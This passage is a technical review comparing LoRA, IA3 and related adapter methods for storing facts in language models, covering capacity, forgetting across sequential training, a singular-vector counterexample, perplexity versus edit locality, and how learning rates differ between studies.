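*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) measured capacity with facts instead of random tokens. Back, Lee and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on fictional phone numbers and CounterFact edits, with ranks from 2 to 1,024 and up to 20,000 tokens of data. Higher-rank adapters stored more, but at any rank, performance fell as the number of facts grew. Adapters on feed-forward blocks and early layers stored more than those on attention or late layers, which agrees with the random-text results.

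The low-rank adapters began to fail well below the capacity estimated from their bit count. A question and answer about one phone number takes perhaps 30 tokens, so 20,000 tokens cover around 700 numbers of 33 bits each, or 23,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on just one square matrix in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B would have 524,000 parameters, enough to store about a million bits. The limit that Back and colleagues found probably reflects their fixed training procedure more than the adapter's size. IA3 could also stop learning new facts well before reaching either of the estimates above.

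They also found that small adapters stored more per parameter than large ones, while Tan and colleagues found the opposite between ranks 1 and 16. These results may be compatible, because the largest adapters had at most 20,000 tokens to learn and may never have been full. Dividing the same amount of data by more parameters would then make them look inefficient.

This raises the possibility of giving each group of facts its own small adapter. On 64,000 tokens of phone numbers, several small LoRA adapters stayed accurate when the right one was always switched on, but one large adapter of the same total size did not. Choosing the adapter automatically was much harder. On questions about recent research papers, a standard text-similarity search picked the wrong adapter often enough that a single adapter for all the papers could do better. Merging adapters didn't avoid the problem. Accuracy fell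 steadily as Back and colleagues merged more of them, even when every merged adapter was relevant. IA3 adapters are small enough to keep one per fact, but a server would still have to select the right one for each question.

As in *AKEW*, raw articles made poor training material. On the research papers, training Llama on 40 generated questions and answers per paper instead of the original text raised its score from 3.2 to 5.9 out of 10.

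### Eight kinds of text in a row

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, studied forgetting by training a model on 200,000 tokens of each of eight kinds of text, one after another, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles, financial news, books and film reviews. After every stage they measured perplexity on all eight. Their method, GAIN, multiplies the outputs of the attention heads by trained gains, and a larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the feed-forward activations.

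An appendix repeats the experiment with IA3, but only in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and at a single learning rate, 0.001. The table averages the results for the first seven kinds of text. A negative number is an improvement on the original model.

| Method | Right after training on each | After all eight |
|---|---|---|
| IA3 | −16.8% | −14.2% |
| GAIN | −11.1% | −10.5% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.001 | −21.4% | +17.9% |
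| LoRA, learning rate 0.0003 | −17.6% | +9.3% |

The first column shows that IA3 lost part of its improvement on all seven kinds of text, and more than half on medical abstracts. This contradicts Yao and colleagues, who describe IA3's 14.2% as a sign that later training helps with earlier subjects. IA3 did forget much less than LoRA, which ended up worse than if it had never been trained. The LoRA run at the lower rate is the fairest comparison, because it improved about as much as IA3 at each stage and still lost all of that improvement.

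The IA3 run is also not fully independent of GAIN, although Yao and colleagues present the two as separate methods that confirm the same principle. Gains on a head's output are equivalent to value gains, so in GPT-2, GAIN-FFN is IA3 without the key gains, assuming IA3's gains were in the usual places. Yao and colleagues' results for GAIN-FFN in larger models are therefore more relevant to IA3. In five models with up to 70 billion parameters, GAIN-FFN left performance on earlier text 7–13% better than at the start, while LoRA left it 18–36% worse.

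LoRA can avoid forgetting, however. When Yao and colleagues mixed in 16 stored sequences from each earlier kind of text, LoRA finished with a 13.7% improvement, about the same as GAIN-FFN without stored text. In a longer run with 19 kinds of text, LoRA finished slightly better than the original model even without stored text. An editor who can include unchanged facts in the training data may therefore not need IA3 to prevent forgetting.

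### Does the column space explain it?

Yao and colleagues explain the difference using the column space of a weight matrix W, the set of all outputs it can produce. Multiplying the columns of W by positive gains leaves this set unchanged, while adding BA can introduce new output directions. They argue that these new directions cause forgetting.

The first part is true but doesn't distinguish the two methods. The second feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Large has 5,120 columns of 1,280 numbers each. Unless the matrix is unusually degenerate, those columns span all 1,280 dimensions, so LoRA can't add a new direction. The same is true of a square attention matrix of full rank. Any update to these matrices, including one that ruins the model, therefore stays inside the column space.

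They also claim that multiplying by gains leaves a matrix's singular vectors unchanged and alters only its singular values. (The leading right singular vector is the input direction that the matrix amplifies most.) A small example shows that this is false in general. Let

W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and S = diag(2, 1), so that SW = [[2, 2], [0, 1]]

The leading right singular vector of W makes an angle of 58.3° with the first axis. For SW the angle is 48.6°, so doubling one row turns the vector by almost 10°.

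Their measurements are more useful than the proof. After all eight stages, they measured the overlap between the ten leading right singular vectors of the attention output matrix and the original ten, in five of the model's 36 layers. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space.

| Method | Overlap | Size of weight change | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | 0.91 | 10% | −13.4% |
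| GAIN | 0.88 | 14% | −9.8% |
| DoRA | 0.56 | 23% | +14.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.53 | 24% | +11.7% |

If gains preserved singular vectors, the first two overlaps would be exactly 1. They are lower than that, but still much higher than those of LoRA and DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size of the weights separately. But the weights also changed only about half as much, and a smaller change would normally preserve more directions and cause less forgetting. The measurements don't separate the effect of preserving directions on forgetting from the effect of changing the weights less, and they don't include IA3.

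*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with a separate memory for short word sequences and finds that a model whose internal states drift little in general doesn't necessarily retain more of what it learned.

A simpler explanation fits the data equally well. If an input barely activates a channel, multiplying that channel by a moderate gain keeps its activation small, whereas LoRA's update can add a large output for inputs that previously produced almost none.

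### Perplexity is not locality

Low forgetting on whole kinds of text is weak evidence that an edit has left closely related facts intact. Suppose a test text of 10,000 tokens contains one question about React, and an edit cuts the probability of "Meta" there from 90% to 1%. The loss on that token rises by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss over the text rises by only 0.00045, which raises perplexity by less than 0.05%. An adapter could therefore break every fact about Meta's software while barely changing the perplexity of such a text.

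The different kinds of text also shared a benefit that two edits may not. When Yao and colleagues trained GAIN-FFN separately on five kinds of text, the five sets of gains shared 20–40% of their variation. Keeping only this shared part preserved 81% of the benefit to other text, so much of what the model learned was probably a general correction. PyTorch and React have no such shared benefit, because the edit needs "Google" for PyTorch and "Meta" for React. The low control accuracy of Ngugi's direct IA3 run also suggests that multiplying instead of adding may not protect other facts.

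### When IA3 made a model worse

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result with reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and received a reward whenever the final answer was right. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5 |
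| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| Normalisation layers only | 41.8 |
| VeRA | 40.7 |
| IA3 | 22.3 |

These averages differ from the plain means of the six accuracy scores that Yin and colleagues list, which are 36.6 before training, 36.6 with LoRA, and 16.4 with IA3. LoRA's advantage is therefore doubtful, but accuracy still falls sharply with IA3.

Yin and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of parameters, which they say leaves too little room to learn complex reasoning. This could explain a failure to improve, but not by itself a score 18 points below the starting one, because setting every gain to 1 gives back the original model. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, kept its starting score with a similarly small adapter. Training the normalisation layers, which also multiplies channels by gains, kept the starting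 score too.

The learning rate doesn't easily explain the drop in score either. All the methods used 0.00001, which is 1/300 of the rate that Liu and colleagues chose for IA3. Over 1,024 steps, an Adam-type optimiser would move a gain by about 0.01 at most, and it would be strange for changes of 1% to halve a model's score. If the software kept the gains in bfloat16, rounding would have erased each step and left the score unchanged.

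A software problem is at least as plausible. If the program merged the gains into 16-bit weights each time the model wrote solutions and then divided them out again, rounding errors could have built up. Yin and colleagues list the numerical stability of merging as a question for future work. They also say they adapted all seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, which wouldn't be standard IA3. Publishing the final gains, or the score after resetting them to 1, would quickly narrow down the cause.

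Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model a fact. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on their planted codes with rewards instead of target answers, the adapter stored none of them, because the model rarely or never produced the right code and so had almost nothing to learn from. A model that gives "Google" a probability of 0.001 would have a similar problem with the PyTorch edit.

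### Learning rates chosen separately

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* has the fairest comparison of IA3 and LoRA, although its task is very different from factual editing. The model takes films as input and predicts the brain activity of people who watched them. Without an adapter, its predictions had a correlation of 0.291 with the measured activity. IA3 raised this to 0.313 and LoRA to 0.326, so IA3 achieved 62% of LoRA's improvement with 0.64% of its parameters.

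Adding gains to the model's expert networks gave IA3 55 times as many parameters but raised its share only to 76%. Each result comes from one training run, but the differences between IA3 and LoRA are much larger than the variation between repeated LoRA runs.

The researchers tried six learning rates for IA3, from 0.0003 to 0.1, and 0.01 worked best. LoRA used 0.0006, and they say IA3 would have been near its worst at that rate. They suggest this is partly because bfloat16 rounds small rescalings, a problem that LoRA's added updates don't have.

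| Study | IA3's rate | LoRA's rate | Outcome for IA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Far below the original model |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.001 and 0.0003 | Much less forgetting than LoRA |
| *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 62% of LoRA's improvement |

The learning rates used for IA3 differ by a factor of a thousand across studies, and only the brain study searched for a good one. A rate that is too low barely changes the rescaling vectors, so IA3 can appear to cause little forgetting as well as store few facts.

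A high learning rate can also remove IA3's advantage. When Yao and colleagues trained GAIN-FFN at 0.01, the rate that suited IA3 in the brain study, performance on earlier text ended up 13.5% worse than at the start. Some gains had fallen to −1.33 and others had risen above 3. For a factual edit, a search based only on reliability could easily select such a rate, so it should also measure how many neighbouring facts each rate breaks.
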